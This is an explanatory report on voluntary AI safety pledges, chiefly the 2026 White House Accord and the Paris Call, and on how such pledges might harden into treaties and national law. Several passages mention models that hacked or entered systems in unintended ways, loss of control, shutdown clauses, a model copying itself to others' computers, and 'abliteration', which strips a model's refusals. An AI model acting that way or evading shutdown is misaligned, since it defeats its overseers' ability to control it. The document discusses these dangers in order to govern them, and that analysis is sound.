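# Voluntary AI safety pledges as a template for international agreements, and the precedents from other technologies

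## What is a voluntary AI safety pledge, and how could it become an international agreement?

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a public promise by a company or government about how it will build, test, release or oversee artificial intelligence. No law requires it to make or keep the promise. Most pledges concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. A developer might promise to publish the known risks of its systems or to let independent experts evaluate those systems. Developers made both promises, among others, in Paris in November 2026, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

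Voluntary AI safety pledges have existed for several years. Two recent ones raised the question of whether they could become international rules, though neither creates a legal duty. President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) on 29 September 2026, and the Paris Call for AI safety and security (the Paris Call) followed on 9 November 2026.

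### Pledges, codes, standards, laws, declarations and treaties

A company pledge rests on the word of the firm that makes it. The Accord is an example, even though a president signed it alongside the executives. A code of conduct gathers promises into a common list that many firms can adopt. The Group of Seven (G7) governments produced one in 2023, the Hiroshima Process code for developers of advanced AI. A technical standard is more detailed, setting out a specification or procedure closely enough for an engineer or auditor to follow. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or buyer requires it. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

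A national law binds everyone in its jurisdiction, including those who opposed it, and courts and regulators enforce it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the same force in every member state.

Governments also make promises to each other. A non-binding declaration states their shared aims without creating legal duties. The Paris Call is one example, although Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reported that company executives signed it alongside heads of government. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. The AI example is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which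 the Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for written rules that states or companies endorse without taking on a legal duty. Guzman and Meyer (2010) observe in *International Soft Law* that scholars have never reached a consensus about the term.

Whether a document is legally binding depends on the parties' intent, not on its title alone. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Concept of Legalization* that lawyers presume a significant agreement between states to be binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Governments that want no legal duty therefore say so in writing. The states behind the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and human rights, specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. The negotiators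 of a 1992 text on forests put the words "Non-Legally Binding" in its title.

### How a treaty comes to bind, and whom

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 treaty that sets out the rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The United States has not ratified the convention, but this matters less because the convention mostly wrote down customary law that already bound states, as the International Trade Centre explains in LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

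A government first signs the treaty, which expresses support for the text and creates one modest duty. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state formally consents to the full set of duties by ratifying the treaty, usually after obtaining whatever approval its constitution requires. Those duties take effect only once enough states have ratified to meet the treaty's condition for entry into force.

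The AI convention shows how long the gap between these steps can be. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories (20 states and the European Union) and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the three-month waiting period would end on 10 April and the treaty would take effect on 1 May, but only for the parties that had ratified it.

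Ratifying takes longer than signing partly because it can require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries and new domestic rules. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the stalled treaty, says governments also have a political reason for caution, because once in force the convention would set up a conference of its parties that could, over time, shape common expectations of what the text requires. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain the reputational benefit of signing, but the institutions that would follow up on their promises do not yet exist.

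Companies cannot ratify treaties, which get their force from the consent of states. Article 3 of the 1969 convention, in the copy at UNIDO's *Vienna Convention on law of treaties* (2010), preserves the legal force of agreements with "other subjects of international law", but that phrase mainly means international organisations. States can agree to give companies rights through a treaty, such as the right to bring an arbitration claim against a government under an investment treaty. An AI executive who signs a declaration next to a prime minister does not make the company a party to an agreement under international law.

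A treaty duty therefore reaches a company in two steps. The state promises other states that it will regulate, and its legislature or regulator then imposes the duty on firms. The Council of Europe text follows this pattern. Article 1 obliges each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", and Article 3 obliges it to address the risks of private companies' AI and to declare how it will do so. The declarations already differ. Norway stated that it would apply the treaty's principles to private actors, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, and its draft decision on joining, which EU Monitor reproduces, allows implementation "exclusively" through that Act and other EU law. Firms in different countries could therefore face quite different duties under the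 same treaty. If a government failed to pass the duty on, any legal complaint under the treaty would be against the government, not the company.

The convention also leaves out much of what frontier pledges cover. It exempts national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Many promises about frontier models concern the months before release, so a government could not turn those promises into treaty law just by ratifying the convention.

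### Obligation, precision and delegation

A rule's strength depends on more than whether it is binding. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues grade international rules on three dimensions.

Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds those who accept it. When obligation is high, a state must comply in good faith even if its preferences change, and a state injured by a breach is entitled to demand reparation or take proportionate countermeasures. When it is low, other states can complain and apply political pressure but have no legal claim. Precision is how unambiguously a rule states what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as a court or an international agency, have to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules.

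Each dimension can vary without the others. Abbott and colleagues illustrate this with real arrangements, some of which appear below.

| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property |
| High | Low | High | Competition rules of the European Economic Community |
| High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) |
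| High | Low | Low | Ozone convention that preceded it (1985) |
| Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, a UN programme on sustainable development (1992) |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act; technical standards |
| Low | Low | Low | Group of Seven |

The AI convention would belong in the same group as the 1985 ozone convention. It formally binds its parties, but several of its duties are loosely worded. Article 5, for example, requires measures that "seek to ensure" that AI does not undermine democratic institutions. Each party designates its own overseer, parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and any party may leave on about three months' notice. An AI technical standard is nearly the opposite, because an auditor can check a firm against it clause by clause, but no firm has to adopt it.

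The effect of a vague rule depends on who interprets it. European competition rules were mostly imprecise, but over the years European courts and officials developed them into a detailed body of law. Most international rules have no such court. Without one, the actors a rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves, according to Abbott and colleagues. The same problem arises when a company promises "appropriate" safeguards and then decides for itself what is appropriate.

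A more precise rule is not always stricter. If drivers normally go at 50 miles per hour, "drive slowly" may slow them more than a limit of 55. The scheme's three dimensions also describe only a rule's legal character, not whether anyone obeys it. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out on purpose, so that researchers can investigate separately whether greater legalization produces better behaviour, and they do not treat greater legalization as better in itself.

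The scheme does make clear what "hardening" means. A voluntary rule hardens when it becomes binding, more precise or subject to outside enforcement. Each of these changes corresponds to one of the three dimensions, and a pledge can harden along one without hardening along the others.

### What it would mean to use a pledge as a template

People who call a pledge a template for an international agreement may have any of three things in mind.

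Governments may want to copy a pledge's text into a treaty. A non-binding declaration can have the same substantive content as a treaty, but a drafter would have to change the subject of nearly every sentence. For example, "The company will test its models" becomes "each party shall ensure that developers in its territory test their models". Every government that agrees then needs a law and an authority with the staff to apply it.

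Others want to copy the institutions that let someone other than the promising party verify whether it has kept its promise. An outside auditor, a public testing institute or a channel for incident reports could spread from one country to another even if no two governments adopted the same text. But an arrangement that works inside one company or country may not work internationally. A firm can choose and pay its own auditor, but if several governments must trust the findings, the auditor needs to be independent of the firm, and probably of the firm's home government too.

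The remaining possibility is to copy the sequence of making promises first and law afterwards. Human rights law developed in this order. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was aspirational and not very precise, and the later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned ideas from it into binding obligations with modest institutions to implement them. The ozone rules also became stricter quickly, with the detailed Montreal Protocol following the general convention after two years, but this is weaker evidence for AI pledges because the process began with a treaty. Legalization does not always increase over time. Abbott and colleagues mention whaling, where it stayed roughly constant, and exchange rates, where it fell when governments gave up fixed rates for floating ones.

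An argument for one of these meanings does little to support the other two. For example, a pledge's wording could be useless to treaty drafters even if the reporting practice it started is worth keeping.

### Routes from a pledge to an international rule

A pledge can spread across borders in at least five ways, and only one of them ends in a treaty.

- Other governments copy it. They obtain similar promises from companies at home, or sign a declaration with similar content. This is quick, since no parliament has to vote, but the obligation stays low however many governments join.
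- Several national laws converge. Legislatures write similar duties into their own statutes without any agreement between them. A company that sells in all those markets then faces binding rules in each, though no state owes anything to another and any of them can repeal its law.
- A standards body adopts it. Technical experts turn a general promise into a procedure, which raises precision and leaves obligation where it was. Trade law can add some force later, because members of the World Trade Organization must in general base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist.
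- Buyers, insurers or markets require it. A ministry may refuse to buy from a developer that has not joined, or an insurer may refuse cover. The pressure comes from the exclusion cost, which is what a company or state loses by staying outside an arrangement. It can be severe without any new legislation, but it lasts only as long as the buyers and insurers keep insisting.
- States write it into a treaty. They could negotiate a new one or build on the AI convention, whose preamble foresees "further instruments" on specific issues. The conference of the parties would have the task of considering such additions, and it cannot meet before the convention enters into force.

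These routes can combine, and sometimes the binding law comes before the treaty. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, before anyone had signed the AI convention. When it ratified the convention two years later, it declared that it would use the Act to meet its obligations regarding companies.

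## What does the 2026 White House accord say, and who wants it to be a global model?

The one-page Accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump posted it on his Truth Social network on 29 September 2026, after a lunch meeting of nearly two hours with technology executives. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the "super intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred name for AI and doesn't refer to machines that outthink people.

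### What the companies signed

Six executives signed alongside the president: Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Nearly two dozen executives attended the lunch, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026), so most of them did not sign. The guests included Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and representatives of Microsoft and the data company Palantir, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft build their own large models, so the Accord does not cover even the whole American industry.

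The text opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out four "layers of controls and audits", which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reproduces:

1. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), both in training and after release. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, as several had done that summer.
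2. An internal team should make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

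The companies also say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" on safety. The signatories accept that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and they promise to act whether or not any law requires it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes this promise as "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

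### What the text leaves out

The four layers resemble how large American companies already check their accounts. A listed company has internal financial controls, usually an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. Financial auditing has much more legal support, though. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public board has registered and inspected the auditors of listed companies and set their auditing standards, and investors can read the auditor's opinion.

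The Accord has no equivalent. It sets no qualifications for auditors and no rule on who pays them, and the phrase "auditor or evaluator" leaves open what kind of work they do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single test method. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish them. No agency supervises the arrangement, and there is no penalty for a breach. The Accord also has no international clause, and its only reference to other countries is an opening phrase about a positive future "for the American people and the world".

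The auditor's task is also narrow. An auditor who checks whether a company's controls work as intended does not have to judge whether they are strong enough, so a developer with weak controls that worked as designed could pass.

The Accord therefore scores low on all three dimensions that Abbott, Keohane and colleagues use to grade international rules, as does the Group of Seven.

Obligation is low because the companies took on no legal duty. Trump called the document "morally binding". The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove them false. The closing promise that the companies "are committed to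 doing this" is firmer, but "this" refers to the same loosely worded layers. The committee negotiates its own security agreements with companies, and by law these must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The essay also finds the Accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023.

Precision is also low, and the most specific passage is the ban on unintended hacking. Delegation is low because the outside auditor can make assessments but cannot interpret the Accord, settle disputes about it or order a company to do anything.

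### What had happened by December 2026

Within a week, the administration began setting up institutions around the Accord. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body that news reports usually call the AI task force. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline falls in February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

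On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines, citing a White House statement.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
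| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make the Accord more precise, since anyone can check on 1 January whether Nvidia has an auditor. But they are easy to meet. A company can satisfy most of them by appointing people or announcing a process, and the White House statement, as Reuters summarised it, does not define the "minimum" in the minimum standards. Several of the firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had committed to independent evaluators before the Accord, so the audit deadline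 may require little new from them.

By early December, the Accord had led to a task force, a commissioned study and a timetable, and none of the deadlines had arrived.

### The unpublished testing framework

The Accord gives the government no part in testing models, but a separate, earlier executive order does. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks AI companies to give national security agencies access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities before release. It allows 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

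Observers read the order in opposite ways. Politico, as quoted by Semafor, described the shorter window as the industry's latest victory against federal oversight. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as signs of a more careful administration. Both readings are reasonable. The order is weaker than its draft, but it is more cautious than the same president's position in January 2025, when he told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI.

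An order of this kind needs a framework that sets out which models companies should submit and what the agencies will test. The White House announced on 3 August that this framework was final, but did not release the text, the test metrics or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the White House does not appear to have published it since.

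Some of the secrecy may be justified. A published list of cyber tests could help a developer train its model to pass them, or help an attacker learn what the agencies worry about. But a foreign government that wanted to copy the framework could copy only its outline, which is a voluntary 30-day window before release. It could not see which models qualify, what result would cause concern or what the agencies do when they find a problem, although the companies that have read the framework may have precise details.

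Secrecy also limits verification. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed a procedure they have never seen, and another country could not confirm that its own tests match the American ones. Washington could share the text privately with allies, which might be enough for a few governments with close intelligence ties, but a standards body has to publish a procedure before companies around the world can follow it.

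### Could a regulator punish a broken promise?

The main argument for the Accord is flexibility. Developers release new models every few months, and a company can revise its own controls faster than a legislature can amend a law. Londono (2026) makes this case in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He adds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, could punish a company that breaks a public promise, even a voluntary one.

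In the Accord, the president also endorsed outside evaluation of AI models, though his administration's support had been in doubt. Eastland reports that Trump officials had distrusted the organisations best placed to evaluate models because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Critics in Congress were unimpressed, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

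Londono's point about the FTC is the most substantial of these, because the agency could help enforce the Accord without new legislation. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices, even if no law required the company to make it. Most cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts detailed duties for years to come. Companies usually face large penalties only if they then violate the order. Facebook, now Meta, accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking it.

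Deception enforcement works best against clear factual claims, and most of the Accord does not make them. The FTC would find it hard to show that a company had deceived anyone about what it "believes" companies "should" do. The December deadlines are a better basis for a case. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had examined its controls and no auditor had, the FTC would have an ordinary deception case. But the FTC would want a statement from the company itself, and the White House announced the deadlines on the companies' behalf.

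The FTC can punish a firm for breaking a promise but not for refusing to make one, so Microsoft, which did not sign anything on 29 September, risks nothing under the Accord. Enforcement of this kind makes promises more reliable, but it may also make them weaker, because a legal adviser who wanted to protect a signatory from Section 5 would tell it to promise less and in vaguer terms.

Enforcement also depends heavily on the agency's leadership, because customers and competitors cannot sue under Section 5. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is also a vice chair of the task force working with the signatories on the Accord. That role gives him detailed knowledge of their promises, and perhaps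 an interest in reporting that the Accord is a success.

The FTC can enforce Section 5 in some cases that involve other countries. Congress specified in 2006 that the section covers foreign commerce if important conduct takes place in the United States or if the practice foreseeably causes injury there. An American developer that misled customers in Brazil from an office in California could therefore face an FTC case. But the FTC could do little about a Chinese or French developer with no American business, and no foreign government can require the agency to act on its behalf.

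A country that adopted the Accord's text would need its own law against deceptive claims, and an authority willing to apply that law to AI developers, to fill the FTC's role. The European Union has had a directive on unfair commercial practices since 2005, so parts of the world could build something similar. But each authority would judge the same promise under its own rules, so regulators in different countries could disagree about whether a company had kept it.

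### Who has proposed it as a global model?

Nobody involved in the Accord seems to have explicitly proposed that other countries adopt it. A little-noticed speech or ministry paper could contain such a proposal, but the signatories' best-known remarks were about American companies and American policy. Trump said the document was "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

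Amodei has come closest to describing how a company promise could grow into an international agreement. He did so in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, more than two weeks before the Accord was signed, so it is not an endorsement of the Accord. He argues that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors and that safety research is falling behind. He proposes three escalating steps to slow AI development without halting it. The law firm Holland & Knight discusses these steps in *AI Pacing Agreements*.

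The plan begins with embedded evaluators. A company would give an independent organisation such as METR, which measures the capabilities of AI models, ongoing access to its internal systems, training processes and safety practices, much like the access an employee has. A company can do this on its own, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both said before the Accord that they would.

The next step is industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, which requires several rivals to agree and a government to let them. The step after that is global cooperation, which only states can deliver. In response to Amodei's proposal, Chinese state media said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware.

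Amodei's plan for moving from pledges to agreements has a sensible order. Evaluators inside the companies would give rivals some reason to believe each other, and governments might later rely on the same people for verification. The Accord includes only a weak version of the first step, since an external auditor who assesses whether controls work may have far less access than an evaluator who is present throughout training. Companies could use the Accord's regular meetings to coordinate, but the text contains no commitment to slow down, and Trump had promised that same day not to "stifle" the technology. The text also contains nothing on global cooperation. The most uncertain part of the plan is the move from companies to states, because a government that distrusts American companies may not trust evaluators those companies invited in.

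LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, argue that voluntary commitments are insufficient and propose an international arrangement that doesn't begin with company promises. They want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. Companies that refused would lose access to those markets, rather than face only moral pressure. Independent scrutiny is the only element that their proposal, Amodei's plan and the Accord share, though LaForge and Orr would make it compulsory.

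### The antitrust problem

The coordination that Amodei wants could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that courts could view a joint promise to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, much like an agreement between carmakers to make fewer cars. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver". The Center for AI Safety reports that plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to offer worse products and to improve them more slowly.

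The Center for AI Safety suggests that the Accord's sentence about regular meetings could be the most important part of the document if it works in practice as the waiver Amodei asked for.

A waiver of that kind would be fragile. The president's signature suggests that his Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute the companies for discussing safety. But he cannot suspend a statute with a one-page statement, and a later administration could take a different view. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection for joint research and standards work, but Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial and thinks companies may need a new exemption from Congress.

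The risk also varies with what the companies discuss. When engineers from six firms compare ways to detect a model that tries to break into other systems, they are doing something close to ordinary standards work. An agreement among executives to delay their next models by six months is much closer to a cartel, however good their reasons. Even safety standards can harm competition if the largest firms write rules that only they can afford to follow. Ferguson has warned against companies that use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that would act as a "moat" against competitors.

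An American antitrust exemption does not bind the European Commission, which applies EU competition law to agreements that affect the European market, wherever the companies made them. If developers from Europe or Asia joined the meetings, the group could need clearance from several competition authorities before discussing the pace of development.

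## How far have AI pledges already spread from one country to others?

The Accord has no international clause, but earlier promises by American AI companies spread abroad quickly, and other governments copied some almost word for word. The same few promises, such as outside testing and public reporting of a model's limits, have appeared in five main texts since 2023.

| Text | Who endorsed it | What was new | Legal force |
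|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | A common list of promises | None |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments and the EU | Governments adopted the list | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Published safety frameworks with risk thresholds | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | About two dozen companies | Detailed procedures for testing and reporting | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the AI Act |
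| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 governments for certain, and 9 or 10 companies | Joint promises by governments and companies, and shutdown mechanisms | None |

### From Washington to Hiroshima and Seoul

The Biden White House announced the first list of pledges on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, including to test their systems with outside help, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, label AI-generated images and sound, and report publicly what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises about particular models covered only systems more powerful than any on the market at the time. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulation dealt with substantially the same issues.

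The Biden administration wanted the commitments to influence other countries. On the day it announced them, it said it had consulted 20 governments, including those of Brazil, India, Japan and Nigeria, and that the commitments should support Japan's work as chair of the G7.

The G7 governments and the EU published the Hiroshima code three months later, on 30 October 2023. Its eleven actions repeat much of the American list. For example, both the White House text and the G7 code have companies report their models' "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The G7 code added calls to develop international technical standards and to protect personal data and intellectual property. The American companies had made promises, whereas the G7 governments asked companies to act and did not need any of them to sign.

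The code had no reporting system until February 2025, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, opened a questionnaire based on it. About 20 organisations had published answers by that April. Answering is voluntary, and the companies describe their own practices, so readers can compare the answers but cannot tell from them whether those descriptions are accurate.

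TV BUS's opinion piece *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!* argues that the Hiroshima process soon lost momentum. It says that by 2025 the G7 cared more about making customers trust AI than about making AI safe, and that in 2026 its ministers could welcome little more than a few extra company signatures. In November 2026, however, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called the process a common basis for governing AI and promised to urge other countries to use it, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026). The G7's digital ministers had also discussed frontier models again at an online meeting on 20 October, and the chair's statement raised the option of a high-level expert group, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026).

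The next text, the Seoul commitments, came from an AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. The first 16 companies to agree to them were from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, and four more joined later. The companies affirmed nearly the whole White House list as current best practice and added a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. Each company chose its own thresholds, so two developers could keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of risk.

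The Seoul pledge has also had the widest international reach of any so far. One of its original signatories, Zhipu AI, is Chinese, and so are two of the companies that joined later. In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance published its own safety commitments. Seventeen firms signed them, and they partly overlap with the Seoul pledge, including on testing models for dangerous behaviour. That looks like the first of the routes from pledge to international rule, in which other countries copy a promise without negotiating.

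### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is different because it is backed by a law. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act states these duties broadly, so independent experts wrote the code to explain how developers can meet them.

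Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign has to show this in some other adequate way. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that don't sign are at a modest disadvantage because they have more to prove and less certainty about what will satisfy the regulator.

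Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The code has also become a model for companies' own documents. METR offers a sample safety framework in English, French and Chinese that links to the code's safety chapter.

### The Paris Call

President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, the eve of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many of them by video. The name recalls the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace, another French-led declaration that states and companies signed together. The new text lists the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on. It does not mention the Accord, although two of the Accord's six companies signed the new Call.

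It also cites the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" of 21 September, in which leaders from more than 20 countries asked for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France itself had not signed the call, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

#### Who signed

The official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations, and notes that the list is still changing. The most recent official list, published a day later in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names nine companies and nine governments, the same six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

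The Dutch list is wrong about at least one government, Japan. ASCII.jp and *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) both report that it stayed out. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said on 10 November that it was too early to favour a particular approach. The nine governments on the Dutch page are France and the eight others whose leaders attended, so its compiler may have mistaken attendance for signature. Libnanews reported only that Downing Street had confirmed the British prime minister's participation. Six signatures are therefore certain, and those of Britain and Sierra Leone need confirmation.

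The companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada's list also includes Sakana AI, which is based in Tokyo.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and BetaKit report all four absences, and none of the four appears on either official list. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion without signing. Nvidia and SpaceXAI are also missing, so most of the companies behind the Accord stayed out. A missing signature does not always mean disagreement with the content, because Google had already accepted more detailed duties under the EU code. But no Chinese company signed either, so the Paris Call covers a narrower range of developers than the Seoul commitments did two years earlier.

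#### The three commitments

Governments, researchers and developers first commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It should cover misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over the models. The signatories would publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a public repository, using a standard format. They expect help from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies.

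Such a repository would be useful even to countries that never signed. A small government without a testing institute could use others' findings to compare models. But the text lets signatories decide which findings are sensitive, and a developer would have good reason to call its most worrying results sensitive.

In the next commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, support outside evaluation and build ways of shutting models down. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Governments recognise that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, but they do not promise to pass such a law.

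Under the remaining commitment, the signatories will share information about serious incidents and build early warning systems. Governments promise to open confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without retaliation. This is one of the firmer promises in the text, because anyone can check whether a government has done so. The signatories agree only to explore whether an international cooperation mechanism "would help, and what its scope could be".

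#### The shutdown clause

Developers commit to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The clause applies to training and internal use as well as to public services. This is a substantive addition because a pledge covering only released models would not have applied to several of the incidents of summer 2026, which involved models that companies were still testing.

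The words "within their control" exclude copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish the weights of some of their models, and anyone who has a copy can keep running it whatever the developer does. The phrase could also exclude a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers, which is when a shutdown would matter most.

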